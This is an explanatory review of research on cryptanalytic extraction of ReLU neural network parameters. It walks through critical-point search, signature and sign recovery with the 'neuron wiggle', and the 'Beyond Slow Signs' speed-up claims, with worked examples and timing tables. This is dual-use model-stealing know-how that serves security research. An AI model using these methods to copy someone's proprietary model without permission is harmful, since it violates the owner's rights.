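# Beyond Slow Signs: faster cryptanalytic extraction of neural network parameters

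## How a ReLU network's weights can be read from its outputs

*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, by Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), studies model extraction, which means recovering a neural network's weights, the numbers set by training, by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. The researchers, at the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind, started from the best attack then known and made the step that finds each neuron's missing plus or minus sign up to 14.8 times faster. They also found that most of the time now went into finding the weights themselves, whereas earlier work had assumed that the signs took longest. With their changes, they recovered a network of 16,721 parameters, trained on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, in 98 minutes, while earlier methods needed at least 150.

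That network is very small, like all the others in this line of work. They are fully connected, so every neuron takes in all the outputs of the previous layer. The neuron multiplies each output by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total. Here that function is always ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

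### Copies and imitations

Training a second network on a target network's answers to many inputs can produce a good classifier, but rarely an exact copy. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) measured the gap by repeatedly training networks on one target's labels for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and varying only the random numbers used in training. Agreement on the test images was 93.4%, in a task where test accuracy was about 90%. Fixing every random seed the researchers could control raised agreement only to 93.7%, because graphics processors add some randomness. On uniformly random inputs, with nothing fixed, agreement fell to 60.2%. The 93.4% comes from one dataset and one training recipe, and nobody has proved it to be a limit, but it explains why researchers who wanted an exact copy switched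 from training to solving equations.

The goal is functionally equivalent extraction, which means producing a copy whose outputs match the original's on essentially all inputs of interest. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) call models f and g (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the set. The exact original weights cannot be recovered from outputs alone, because different weights can produce the same outputs. For example, the outputs stay the same if the neurons in a layer are reordered, or if a neuron's bias and incoming weights are doubled and its outgoing weights are halved.

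### What the attacker needs

The main attacks up to 2024 share a set of assumptions, which Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, list as follows:

- The target is a fully connected ReLU network.
- The attacker knows its architecture, that is, the number of layers and the width of each.
- The attacker can submit any input at all, including ones that look nothing like an image.
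- The target returns its raw outputs, the full numerical result, with no rounding or other processing.
- The target computes in 64-bit arithmetic.

These assumptions favor the attacker. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov regarded only the ReLU assumption as fundamental, but they conceded that adding noise or returning only the predicted label would easily break their attack. Later work has removed individual assumptions. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues use only the predicted labels in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) does not require a known architecture.

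### Reading one neuron

The 2020 attack relies on the shape of the ReLU function, which passes a neuron's value along unchanged if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between these two cases, the network is a linear function of its input plus a constant. The slope of the output changes only where some neuron's value before the ReLU is zero. An input at which this happens is called a critical point of that neuron.

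To find critical points, the attacker draws a straight line through the input space and measures the slope of the output at two places on it. Equal slopes suggest that no neuron switches in between. If the slopes differ, the attacker extends the two straight pieces until they cross and queries the network at the crossing. If the output matches the predicted value, the crossing is a critical point. Any other output means that several neurons have switched, so the attacker splits the interval and tries again. Attacks as recent as the one in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) still begin with this kind of search.

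Close to a critical point x*, the network is the sum of one bending term, c·ReLU(w·x + b), and a part that is linear plus a constant. Here w holds the neuron's weights, b is its bias, and c is the unknown effect of the later layers. The attacker takes a small step e in some direction d, forwards and backwards, and computes a second difference:

f(x* + e·d) − 2f(x*) + f(x* − e·d) = e · c · |w·d|

The linear part cancels because a straight line's second difference is zero. The remaining term depends on this one neuron. The factor c is the same in every direction, so it cancels when the attacker divides one second difference by another.

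Take f = 3 ReLU(2x₁ − 4x₂ + 2), a network with a single neuron. The input (1, 1) is a critical point, since 2 − 4 + 2 = 0. With a step of size e, the second difference is 6e along x₁ and 12e along x₂, so the second weight is twice as large as the first in magnitude. To find out whether the two weights have the same sign, the attacker steps along both inputs together. Weights of the same sign would give 18e, but the result is 6e, so their signs are opposite. The weights are therefore proportional to (1, −2). This is the neuron's signature, which gives its weights up to a common factor whose size and sign are unknown.

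The neuron's value at (1, 1) is zero, so its bias is b = −(1·1 − 2·1) = 1. The true weights and bias, (2, −4, 2), are twice the recovered (1, −2, 1), but a larger output weight makes up for the missing factor of 2. Only the output layer remains to be recovered. It has no ReLU after it, so a few queries give a linear system for its weights. With h = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1), the input (2, 1) gives h = 1 and an output of 6, while (1, 1) gives h = 0 and an output of 0. The attacker concludes that f = 6h, which is the same function as the target.

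### Going deeper

In a network with several hidden layers, an attacker cannot tell from a bend in the output alone which neuron or layer caused it. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov therefore collect many more critical points than there are neurons, enough to have at least two for every neuron, and run the first-layer calculation on all of them. Critical points of the same first-layer neuron yield the same signature. For a neuron in a later layer, the result depends on which earlier neurons are on, so two of its critical points almost never give the same signature, and the attacker sets them aside for later.

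Once the attacker knows the first layer, including its signs, they can compute its outputs for any input and treat them as the inputs of a network one layer shorter. Cryptographers call this peeling off a layer. The attacker then repeats the attack on the remaining network, but can no longer change the current layer's inputs one at a time. Instead, they move the original network's input in many random directions, use the recovered layers to calculate how each step changes the current layer's inputs, and solve a linear system for the weights.

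The solution is usually a partial signature, meaning that it has gaps. At a typical critical point, about half of the previous layer's neurons are off, and a weight attached to a neuron that outputs zero does not affect the measurement. Suppose one critical point gives (1, −2, ?, 4) and another gives (?, 1, 3, −2). On the two positions they share, the first is −2 times the second. Multiplying the second by −2 and filling the gaps gives (1, −2, −6, 4). If no single factor matches two partial signatures on the positions they share, they must belong to different neurons.

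Rounding errors limit how many layers can be recovered this way. A second difference subtracts nearly equal numbers, which loses digits of precision. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov put the error at about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer and 10⁻⁴ in the second, which can be enough to prevent recovery of the third. They added a step now known as precision improvement. From the recovered weights they calculate where a neuron's critical points should be, search nearby for the real ones, and solve for the weights again. In their tests this cut the relative error from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ or better.

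### The missing sign

The signature (1, −2) in the example fits the measurements, but so does (−1, 2). The reason is a small identity:

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z

Flipping a neuron changes the output by a multiple of z, which is linear plus a constant, so second differences cancel the change. For example, 3 ReLU(2x₁ − 4x₂ + 2) and 3 ReLU(−2x₁ + 4x₂ − 2) differ by 6x₁ − 12x₂ + 6, and both produce second differences of 6e, 12e and 6e at (1, 1). The one bit still unknown is the sign, which determines the side of its boundary on which the neuron is active. In a one-neuron network, the sign is easy to find because the output is flat on the side where the neuron is off. In a wider layer, the other active neurons add slopes on both sides, and usually neither side is flat.

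A wrong sign disrupts the attack on the next layer, because a flipped neuron is on exactly where the original is off. At (2, 1) the correctly recovered neuron outputs 1 and the flipped one outputs 0, and at (0, 1) these outputs are swapped. The attack on the next layer takes these outputs as known inputs. Its equations therefore omit a contribution that is present at some critical points and include one that is absent at others, so partial signatures of the same neuron no longer agree and cannot be merged. Adjusting the next layer's weights cannot in general repair this, because the correction needed is z itself. That is a function of the layer before the flipped neuron, and a fully connected network has no connection that skips a layer. Foerster and colleagues also report that signature recovery in the next layer fails after a single wrong sign.

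For networks whose layers shrink quickly enough, the 2020 attack recovers the neurons' signs with little computation. The attacker finds a change of input that moves one neuron and leaves the rest of its layer unchanged, and the output then changes only on the side where that neuron is active. For other networks, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov try every combination of signs. For each one, they compute the layer's outputs at a varied set of critical points that all belong to one neuron in the next layer, then check whether a single set of weights and a bias could make that neuron zero at all of them. A wrong combination almost certainly fails this check.

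The test passes or rejects the layer as a whole, so the attacker cannot determine the signs one by one. Each neuron has two possible signs, which gives a layer of n neurons 2ⁿ combinations: about a million for 20 neurons, 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64, and 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ for 256. The computation therefore grows exponentially, although the number of queries grows only linearly.

### What the 2020 attack recovered

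In the notation below, 784-128-1 is a network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and one output. The error is an upper bound on the difference between the outputs of the original and the copy.

| Network | Parameters | Queries (approx.) | Worst-case output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
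| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | 140,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The accuracy was a large advance. On the 784-128-1 network, the earlier weight-recovery attack of Jagielski and colleagues used fewer than half as many queries but had a worst-case error of about 34. However, none of the six networks was both large and deep. The network with 100,480 parameters, trained on MNIST and recovered in under an hour, has one hidden layer. The deepest has three hidden layers but only 1,110 parameters. In all six, every hidden layer after the first has at most 20 neurons.

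### Signs in polynomial time

In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023, presented at Eurocrypt 2024), Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues estimate that the faster 2020 method needs each layer to be about half as wide as the one before, which is true of few networks. They replace the exponential search with three methods whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Two of these solve linear systems, one for the first two hidden layers and one for the last. For the layers in between, they use the neuron wiggle, a small input change designed to move one neuron as much as possible and the others as little as possible.

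Canales-Martínez and colleagues demonstrated their method on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.25 million parameters. It was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and classified 52% of the test images correctly, which is normal for a fully connected network on that task. An exhaustive search would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ combinations of signs in each layer. They reported finding all the signs in about 30 minutes on a 256-core computer.

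That time is projected from the wiggle's average of 234 seconds per neuron, at which 256 cores working on one neuron each would finish a layer in about four minutes. But a layer is finished only when its slowest neuron is, and one neuron in the seventh layer took 684 seconds. Spreading the work more evenly might reduce this delay, and even a few hours would be trivial compared with the time needed to try all 2²⁵⁶ sign combinations.

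More importantly, the experiment assumed that the attacker already had the signature of every neuron, as Canales-Martínez and colleagues state. They left recovering those signatures from eight layers to the 2020 method, which had been shown to work on three. Liu and colleagues stress that the result was not an end-to-end attack.

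## Recovering signs with 15 tests per neuron instead of 200

Foerster and colleagues use the neuron wiggle of Canales-Martínez and colleagues, but they test each neuron 15 times instead of 200 and leave the most doubtful signs undecided until the next layer. Whether the other 185 tests help depends on how the wiggle fails.

### One wiggle test

When the test begins, the attacker knows all the earlier layers, including their signs, and the signature of the neuron in question. The test has five steps:

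1. Find a critical point x* of the neuron.
2. Choose a small change δ in the layer's inputs, parallel to the neuron's recovered weights. Of all changes of the same length, this one moves the neuron's value the most. The attacker can compute it without the sign, because flipping the weights only reverses δ.
3. Carry δ back to the network's input. Near x* the earlier layers act as a linear map, but neurons that are off block some directions. The attacker therefore projects δ onto the changes that the earlier layers can produce, and solves a linear system for an input change Δ that produces the result.
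4. Query the network at x*, x* + Δ and x* − Δ.
5. Compare the two output changes. The neuron is on at only one of the two outer points, and the output should move more on that side. If that is the plus side, the recovered weights have the right sign. Otherwise the attacker flips them.

In the earlier single-neuron example, f = 3 ReLU(2x₁ − 4x₂ + 2), the critical point is (1, 1) and the signature is (1, −2), so the attacker can take Δ = (0.1, −0.2). The output is 0 at the critical point, 3 on the plus side at (1.1, 0.8), and 0 on the minus side at (0.9, 1.2). The output changes more on the plus side, so (1, −2) has the right sign. An attacker who had started from (−1, 2) would have found the larger change on the minus side and flipped the signs of the weights.

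The change must be small enough that no other neuron switches on or off, and 64-bit arithmetic limits how small it can be. But the attacker needs only the signature of the neuron being tested, which helps if they do not know the layer's width. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* reports that overestimating the width produces fake neurons with random signs but does not affect the tests of the real ones.

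### When a test gives the wrong answer

In a real layer, Δ moves the other neurons too. Assuming random weights, Canales-Martínez and colleagues estimate that in a layer with n neurons and n inputs, each of the other neurons moves about 1/√n as far as the target, which is one sixteenth for n = 256. But the combined movement of the other 255 neurons is about as large as the target's.

When the attacker controls only d of the n directions, the target neuron's movement shrinks by a factor of about √(d/n), while the other neurons' movement stays the same. In the CIFAR-10 network that Canales-Martínez and colleagues attacked, d averages 68 in the deeper layers, so the target's movement roughly halves.

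To see when this causes an error, suppose that adding Δ turns the target neuron on. Let T be the neuron's own effect on the output, and R the combined effect of the other active neurons in its layer. The output changes by T + R on the plus side. On the minus side the target is off and the others move the opposite way, so the change is −R. The test is right when

|T + R| > |R|

If T and R have the same sign, this always holds. If their signs differ, it holds only when |T| > 2|R|. With T = 3 and R = −1, the output changes by 2 on the active side and by 1 on the inactive side, so the test gives the right sign. With T = 1.5 and R = −1, the changes are 0.5 and 1, and the attacker picks the wrong sign even though the target's effect is larger than the combined effect of all the others.

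The attacker cannot check this condition in advance. They see T + R and −R but do not know which is which. They also cannot measure the other neurons' contributions separately, because x* is not a critical point of those neurons.

### What more votes can and cannot do

To handle wrong tests, Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested s = 200 critical points per neuron and took the majority sign. T and R vary between critical points because different neurons are active in the later layers, and they expected most points to give the correct sign. The confidence is the share of tests that agree with the majority, and it runs from 0.5 to 1. *Normal Alignment* (2026), on recovering signs from predicted labels alone, still describes the wiggle as a heuristic that needs many votes because any one may be wrong.

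On the CIFAR-10 network, this procedure gave the wrong sign for 10 of 2,048 neurons. Seven of these were in layers where the attacker can use one of the other two sign methods, and the other three were in the seventh layer. All ten had low confidence. Canales-Martínez and colleagues recommended re-examining the least confident 10% of neurons and called the errors "fixable by testing more critical points".

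More tests might well have corrected the signs of some of these neurons. One neuron in the seventh layer got the wrong sign by 105 votes to 95, and 200 flips of a fair coin would give at least 105 heads about a quarter of the time.

Foerster and colleagues tried more tests on a wider range of networks and found that the extra tests seldom help. The confidence of a typical neuron settles after about 10 tests. The number of correct signs barely rises after 15 tests per neuron, and for many models it stops rising by 25. Neurons with correctly recovered signs usually have a confidence above 0.75, while those with wrong signs average 0.64.

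A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that the tests of one neuron are independent and each is right with the same probability. The chance that the majority is right is then:

| Chance that one test is right | Majority of 15 | Majority of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.60 | 79% | 99.7% |
| 0.55 | 65% | 91% |
| 0.40 | 21% | 0.2% |

Fifteen tests are enough to recover the sign of most neurons. Cutting the number of tests from 200 to 15 does reduce accuracy for neurons where each test has only a slightly better than even chance of giving the right sign. But if that chance is below one half, more tests make the attacker more confident in the wrong sign.

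The test's chance of being right can fall below one half only if T and R oppose each other at more than half of the neuron's critical points, because the test cannot fail when they agree. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had already described how this can happen in the last hidden layer. Each neuron there affects the output through one fixed weight, so the later layers add no variation between critical points. If that weight is unfavorable, the test keeps giving the neuron the wrong sign.

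The wiggle also fails often in very small networks. Liu and colleagues ran it on seven layers of an MNIST network with eight neurons per hidden layer. It found every sign in only two layers and missed one to three of the eight signs in each of the other five. The wiggle moves the other neurons more in such a network because random directions are further from perpendicular in few dimensions. The network's single output also makes the signs harder to recover. With ten outputs, the attacker can compare the changes in all of them together, and R is less likely to oppose T in most of them at once.

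*Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest increase in s. On two networks where 200 tests had left between 29 and 52 wrong signs per layer, raising the number to 2,000 and then 4,000 tests per neuron corrected none of them. This is weaker evidence about ReLU networks, because a PReLU neuron multiplies negative values by a slope instead of blocking them. Every slope in these two networks was above 0.9, so a neuron affects the output almost equally whether its value is positive or negative. This removes most of the difference that the wiggle is meant to detect.

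### Easy and hard neurons

Foerster and colleagues attribute hard neurons to neighbors, which are neurons in the same layer with nearly the same weights. Any change that moves a neuron also moves its neighbor. Suppose the target neuron has an output coefficient of 1 and contributes T = 1, while a neighbor moves 0.9 times as far and has a coefficient of −0.8. The neighbor alone then gives R = −0.72. The output changes by 0.28 on the target's active side and by 0.72 on its inactive side, so the test picks the wrong sign. If the neighbor's coefficient usually has the opposite sign to the target's, the error will recur at most critical points.

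Beyond Slow Signs tests this explanation on two hard neurons in a 784-32x8-1 network trained on MNIST (784 inputs, eight hidden layers of 32 neurons and one output). It moves a neuron away from its neighbors by adding random noise to its weights, and closer by shifting its weights towards the middle of the nearest cluster. Sign recovery gave the correct sign with high confidence when the neuron was far from its neighbors, but the wrong sign, also with high confidence, when it was close to them.

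The experiment covered only two neurons in one network, but it changed the distance directly, so it is better evidence than a correlation across neurons would be. It also shows that although low confidence is a useful warning of a wrong sign, a neuron in a tight enough cluster can have the wrong sign even when confidence isn't low.

### What a wrong sign costs

To measure the damage, Foerster and colleagues flipped the signs of hard neurons in the second layer of a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, and compared its predictions with those of the original:

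| Flipped signs | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.945 |
| 5 | 0.55 to 0.68 |
| 28 | 0.268 |

With the rest of the network intact, one wrong sign among the layer's 128 neurons changed about one prediction in 18. But a single wrong sign would stop an attacker who works layer by layer, because it makes signature recovery fail in the next layer. Even the 10 errors in 2,048 signs were therefore too many for a complete attack, unless the attacker had another way to correct them.

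### Leaving the hard signs for the next layer

After 15 tests, the attacker accepts the sign of every neuron with a clear majority and leaves undecided those with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, meaning a vote of 8 to 7 or 9 to 6. If k neurons are undecided, there are 2ᵏ possible combinations of their signs. The attacker starts recovering the next layer under each combination in parallel and stops every run that produces an error. Only the run with the correct signs should remain.

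Some wrong runs fail while the attacker is still recovering signatures. The rest should fail what Foerster and colleagues call the sample distance check, in the next round of wiggle tests. If no neuron switches at x*, the output follows a straight line there, and the changes on the two sides are equal in size. The check therefore rejects a critical point when the two changes differ by 10⁻¹³ or less. This threshold lies between the output change from a correct wiggle, typically about 10⁻⁹, and the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic, about 10⁻¹⁵.

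An occasional rejection means little, so the attacker tries another critical point. But the search for new critical points relies on the recovered signature. If the signature is wrong, the search keeps returning points where the neuron does not switch, and the check keeps failing. After 10 to 20 failures in a row, the attacker can be fairly sure that something is wrong. At five queries per check, this takes at most about 100 queries.

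The pattern of failures also helps locate the mistake. A wrong sign in the previous layer makes every signature in the current layer wrong. If only one or two neurons fail, the previous layer's signs were probably right, and the attacker needs to recover only those neurons' signatures again.

The 100 queries cover only the check of a combination of signs. Before checking a wrong combination, the attacker may have to recover signatures for the whole next layer, which takes much more work. Five undecided neurons can require up to 32 such recoveries, and ten can require up to 1,024. Running the recoveries in parallel on enough computers keeps the elapsed time about the same, but the number of queries still grows. The runs can share the general search for critical points, but each needs its own targeted search for the missing parts of signatures.

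### How far the remedy can be trusted

The number of sign combinations to try still grows exponentially, but with k instead of the layer's width. A layer of 256 neurons with four undecided requires 16 combinations instead of about 10⁷⁷. The method therefore works only if k stays small and the undecided group contains all the wrong signs.

Foerster and colleagues counted wrong signs in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with hidden layers of 4 to 256 neurons. In each of 13 networks, at most 4 neurons had the wrong sign after 15 tests per neuron. They excluded another MNIST network, with 256 neurons per hidden layer, where 10 neurons had the wrong sign. They argued that MNIST does not need layers that wide, so the network contains many near-duplicate neurons that pruning would remove. This is plausible, but an attacker does not choose how wide the target is or whether its owner has pruned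 it.

The 13 networks also all seem to have eight hidden layers, since seven widths and two datasets give 14 networks, of which one was excluded. MNIST networks with two hidden layers had significantly more wrong signs. Foerster and colleagues consider this unimportant because most real targets are deeper, but the network in their main result, recovered in 98 minutes, has two hidden layers.

A second problem is that in 4 of the 13 networks, one neuron with the wrong sign fell outside the low-confidence group. None of the 2ᵏ combinations is then correct, so every run should fail. Foerster and colleagues suggest another round of 15 tests, in which such a neuron's recovered sign typically changes, which identifies it. This works for neurons whose tests are right about half the time. But a neuron whose tests are right 40% of the time would get at least 10 wrong votes out of 15, and so fall outside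 the low-confidence group, in about 40% of first rounds. A second round would give the correct sign only 21% of the time.

A cut-off above 0.6 would catch more errors, since wrong signs have an average confidence of 0.64. Liu and colleagues use 0.75. But a higher cut-off can leave many neurons undecided. In three middle layers of the CIFAR-10 network of Canales-Martínez and colleagues, about a tenth of the 256 neurons had a confidence of 0.74 or less. Leaving about 25 neurons undecided would give about 34 million combinations of signs to search. Liu and colleagues later replaced this search with a method that runs in polynomial time.

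Foerster and colleagues also did not build the parallel search. Their code recovers one layer at a time and assumes all previous layers are correct. They tested the parts of the remedy, such as the number of wrong signs and the behavior of the check, but did not run an attack that used the next layer to settle the undecided signs.

### The speed-up

They did measure the time saved on the wiggle itself, using the second layer of ten small networks trained on random data. These are some of Foerster and colleagues' results, with both versions running in the same code:

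| Network | Signs with s = 200 | Signs with s = 15 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-5x2-1 | 0.82 s | 0.05 s | 16.4 |
| 30-15x2-1 | 2.37 s | 0.16 s | 14.8 |
| 50-25x2-1 | 4.98 s | 0.34 s | 14.7 |
| 70-35x2-1 | 10.58 s | 0.77 s | 13.7 |
| 100-50x2-1 | 20.47 s | 1.82 s | 11.3 |

Across all ten networks, the speed-up ranges from 11.3 to 16.4. The abstract's "up to 14.8 times" matches the 30-15x2-1 network, although the smallest network had a larger speed-up. Most of the gain comes from reducing s, because the wiggle's running time is proportional to s and 200/15 is 13.3, close to the average speed-up of 13.7. The times exclude any work on undecided neurons, which the remedy moves into the recovery of the next layer's signatures.

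## Which step takes the time: the 2024 measurements

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov correctly identified sign recovery as the slowest part of the 2020 attack, which used an exhaustive search for the signs. For a layer of 30 neurons in a small network, Foerster and colleagues put that search at 5.4 million seconds, or about two months. The neuron wiggle made the search unnecessary, but Canales-Martínez and colleagues published only the running time of their own step, with no query counts and no time for signatures. Their program was also separate from the 2020 one, and running the two side by side would still have shown sign recovery to be slower.

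### One codebase instead of two

Foerster and colleagues moved both steps into one codebase. The times below are for the second layer of a 100-50x2-1 network trained on random data. The researchers chose this layer because the other layers of such a network are easier to recover.

| Version | Signatures | Signs | Share of time spent on signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate programs, s = 200 | 206.65 s | 844.72 s | 80% |
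| Common code, s = 200 | 206.65 s | 20.47 s | 9% |
| Common code, s = 15 and other changes | 186.53 s | 1.82 s | 1% |

The largest drop in running time came from changing the software. The 2020 program used jax, a numerical library, and answered each query with a plain matrix multiplication. The wiggle program called the predict() function of another library, TensorFlow, for every query. Moving the wiggle to jax made it 41 times faster without changing the method or the number of queries. Across ten random networks, the change of software made it 40 to 191 times faster, while cutting the tests from 200 to 15 made it 11 to 16 times faster. The speed-up from changing the software was largest for the smallest network (from 157 s to 0.82 s), which suggests that most of predict()'s running time was overhead from each call rather than arithmetic.

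This makes running time in seconds a poor guide to an attack on a remote service, where each query would also take network time. Query counts are more useful and support the same conclusion. One wiggle test takes five queries, so 15 tests on each of 64 neurons take 4,800 queries, and even 200 tests per neuron take only 64,000. Recovering the second layer of a 784-64x2-1 network trained on random data took about 900,000 queries in total.

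Recovering signatures also took far longer than recovering signs in a later implementation by other researchers. When Liu and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, the signatures took 19 hours and 18 minutes, and the signs took less than 13 minutes.

### Why the whole attack gains only 1.21 times

In the common code, the old attack on the 100-50x2-1 layer takes 227.12 s, with 206.65 s for signatures and 20.47 s for signs. The new attack takes 188.35 s, with 186.53 s for signatures and 1.82 s for signs, which makes it 1.21 times as fast. Signs made up only 9% of the old total, so finding them instantly would have sped up the old attack by a factor of only 1.10. About half of the 39 seconds saved came from faster signature recovery.

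The speedup was between 1.01 and 1.21 times on nine of the ten random networks. On the tenth, 70-35x2-1, it was 2.52 times, which is the "up to 2.5 times" on the poster that Foerster and colleagues presented at NeurIPS. Nearly all of that gain came from signature recovery, which fell from 107.70 s to 46.15 s. But the old time looks unusually long, since the old program needed only 67.01 s for the next larger network and 96.28 s for the one after that. It may have been an unlucky run, so 1.2 is a better estimate of the usual speedup. On three networks, the new signature recovery was slightly slower than the old.

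### Faster signature recovery

After a general search along random lines, the 2020 attack looks for more critical points of a neuron whose signature is incomplete. Foerster and colleagues changed this targeted search to keep track of which weights are still missing and look for points that would reveal them. They also fixed errors that had sometimes made the search run forever.

They then reduced the number of critical points that the attack stores. The general search continues until every neuron has at least three, and by then easily found neurons may have far more than the attack needs. Each surplus point slows every later round of matching partial signatures. The new version discards points for neurons whose signatures are already complete and points from the targeted search that add no new information.

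Over four extraction seeds, discarding these points made signature recovery on average twice as fast in the second layer of an MNIST network with 64 neurons per hidden layer, and 1.3 times as fast in a random network with 128. It also reduced the number of queries by a factor of 1.2 in both networks.

### Skipping precision improvement

Before precision improvement, the recovered weights have errors of about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁰. The step is meant to reduce them to about 10⁻¹⁵, but the 2020 version did not work on MNIST networks. Foerster and colleagues repaired it, partly by starting the search for new critical points from known ones and by changing the rule for rejecting bad candidates. In an MNIST layer of eight neurons, their changes cut the time for precision improvement from 34.7 to 23.3 seconds per neuron. They report that the step still took 33 times as long as signature recovery and 17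 times as long as sign recovery.

By those two ratios, extracting signs would take twice as long as extracting signatures, which contradicts the main finding. Sign extraction would take about 1.4 seconds per neuron. The old TensorFlow code with s = 15 took 1.2 seconds per neuron on the smallest random network, so this comparison probably used the old code.

Beyond Slow Signs recommends skipping or postponing refinement. The wiggle finds signs just as correctly when the attacker rounds the recovered weights to float32 or float16, although float16 causes more failed tests. The target still computes in float64. Signature recovery in the next layer also works without refinement, with errors of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸, compared with 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ after refinement.

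Losing one digit is harmless in a network with two hidden layers, but Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may grow from layer to layer until deep layers become infeasible to extract. They propose refining each layer in the background while the attack continues, then swapping in the better weights. But if refinement takes 33 times as long as signature recovery, the better weights may be ready too late to help with the next few layers.

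Skipping precision improvement also explains the largest speed-up that *Beyond Slow Signs* reports for the whole attack, "up to 6.6 times". That figure comes from the 70-35x2-1 network, where the old attack took 107.70 + 10.58 = 118.28 s. Precision improvement accounts for 63% of the new signature time of 46.15 s. Removing it leaves about 17.08 s, or 17.85 s with the signs, so the speed-up is 118.28 / 17.85 = 6.63.

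But the old time still includes precision improvement. Leaving the step out of both versions gives a gain of 5.0 times if it took the same 29 seconds in the old version, or 2.8 times if it took the same 63% share. Both figures depend on the unusually slow old run. For the 100-50x2-1 network, the published gain without the step is 2.18 times, which falls to between 1.3 and 1.4 when both versions leave it out.

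### Random data against MNIST

The 2020 attack had been timed on networks trained on random data. Foerster and colleagues added networks trained on MNIST and ran both kinds on a computing cluster, without precision improvement. These are the average times over four extraction seeds for the signatures of layer 2, in networks with two hidden layers:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Random data | MNIST |
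|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 s | 13 s |
| 16 | 7 s | 19 s |
| 32 | 23 s | 98 s |
| 64 | 135 s | 496 s |

The MNIST networks took longer than the random-data networks at every width, and 3.7 times as long at 64 neurons. Sign recovery took about the same time for both, at 7.2 s for random data and 6.3 s for MNIST. But the two columns use different training seeds. A second MNIST network of width 64, with the same seed label as the random-data network, took 4,650 s, which is 34 times as long. MNIST networks probably do take longer, but one or two networks per width are too few to show how much longer.

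Foerster and colleagues attribute the difference to neurons that are rarely active. Networks trained on real images have many of them, and inputs that activate them are hard to find. A rarely active neuron's weight is also missing from most of the next layer's partial signatures. If the neuron is active at 1% of a next-layer neuron's critical points, the attacker needs about 100 random critical points to see the missing weight once.

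This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Beyond Slow Signs reports that the weights of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks cluster more tightly around zero. Small weights alone do not make a neuron rarely active, since shrinking all of its weights and its bias by the same factor leaves it active for the same inputs. A more direct test would compare how often each neuron is active with how long its signature takes to recover.

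### Deeper networks

Depth had a much larger effect. Every layer in this table belongs to an MNIST network with 16 neurons per hidden layer, and has just 272 parameters:

| Network | Training seed | Layer | Signatures | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-16x2-1 | s2 | 2 | 19 s | 0.67 s |
| 784-16x8-1 | s2 | 2 | 470 s | 0.67 s |
| 784-16x3-1 | s1 | 2 | 1,854 s | 0.96 s |
| 784-16x3-1 | s1 | 3 | 69,000 s | 0.54 s |
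| 784-16x8-1 | s2 | 4 | 6 of 16 neurons after 36 hours | – |
| 784-16x8-1 | s2 | 8 | 0 of 16 neurons after 36 hours | – |

Extracting the third layer of the 784-16x3-1 network took 19 hours and 44 million queries, and finding its signs took half a second. Across layers 2 and 3, finding the signs took 0.002% of the total time, the same percentage that Foerster and colleagues give in their introduction for larger models.

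"Beyond Slow Signs" attributes the difficulty of extracting deep layers to filling the gaps in partial signatures. Liu and colleagues later found that the method was incomplete, so running it for longer than 36 hours would not have been enough.

Layer 2 also took 25 times as long in the eight-layer network as in the two-layer one, although the layer is the same size in both. One likely reason is that the general search finds critical points from all layers at once. If each layer contributed equally, half the points would belong to layer 2 in the smaller network but only an eighth in the larger one. The attacker would then need four times as many points and up to 16 times as many comparisons between them.

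The earlier papers had warned about depth mainly for expansive networks, whose inner layers have more neurons than inputs. The 784-16x8-1 network is not expansive, but the attack still failed on its fourth layer.

### Training and extraction seeds

Extracting the layer 2 signatures took 496 s for one MNIST network and 4,650 s for another, although both had the form 784-64x2-1 and their training differed only in the random seed. This ninefold difference is larger than most speed-ups in the literature, so a researcher who tests an old method on one network and a new method on the other could easily report an improvement that does not exist.

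The extraction seed also affects both running time and accuracy. On layer 2 of the 784-16x3-1 network, seed 40 finished in 54 seconds with every neuron correct. Seeds 0, 10 and 42 each took over 1,000 seconds and got 4, 5 and 10 of the 16 neurons wrong. The average of 1,854 s in the table above therefore doesn't represent any of the four runs well, and it includes the three that failed.

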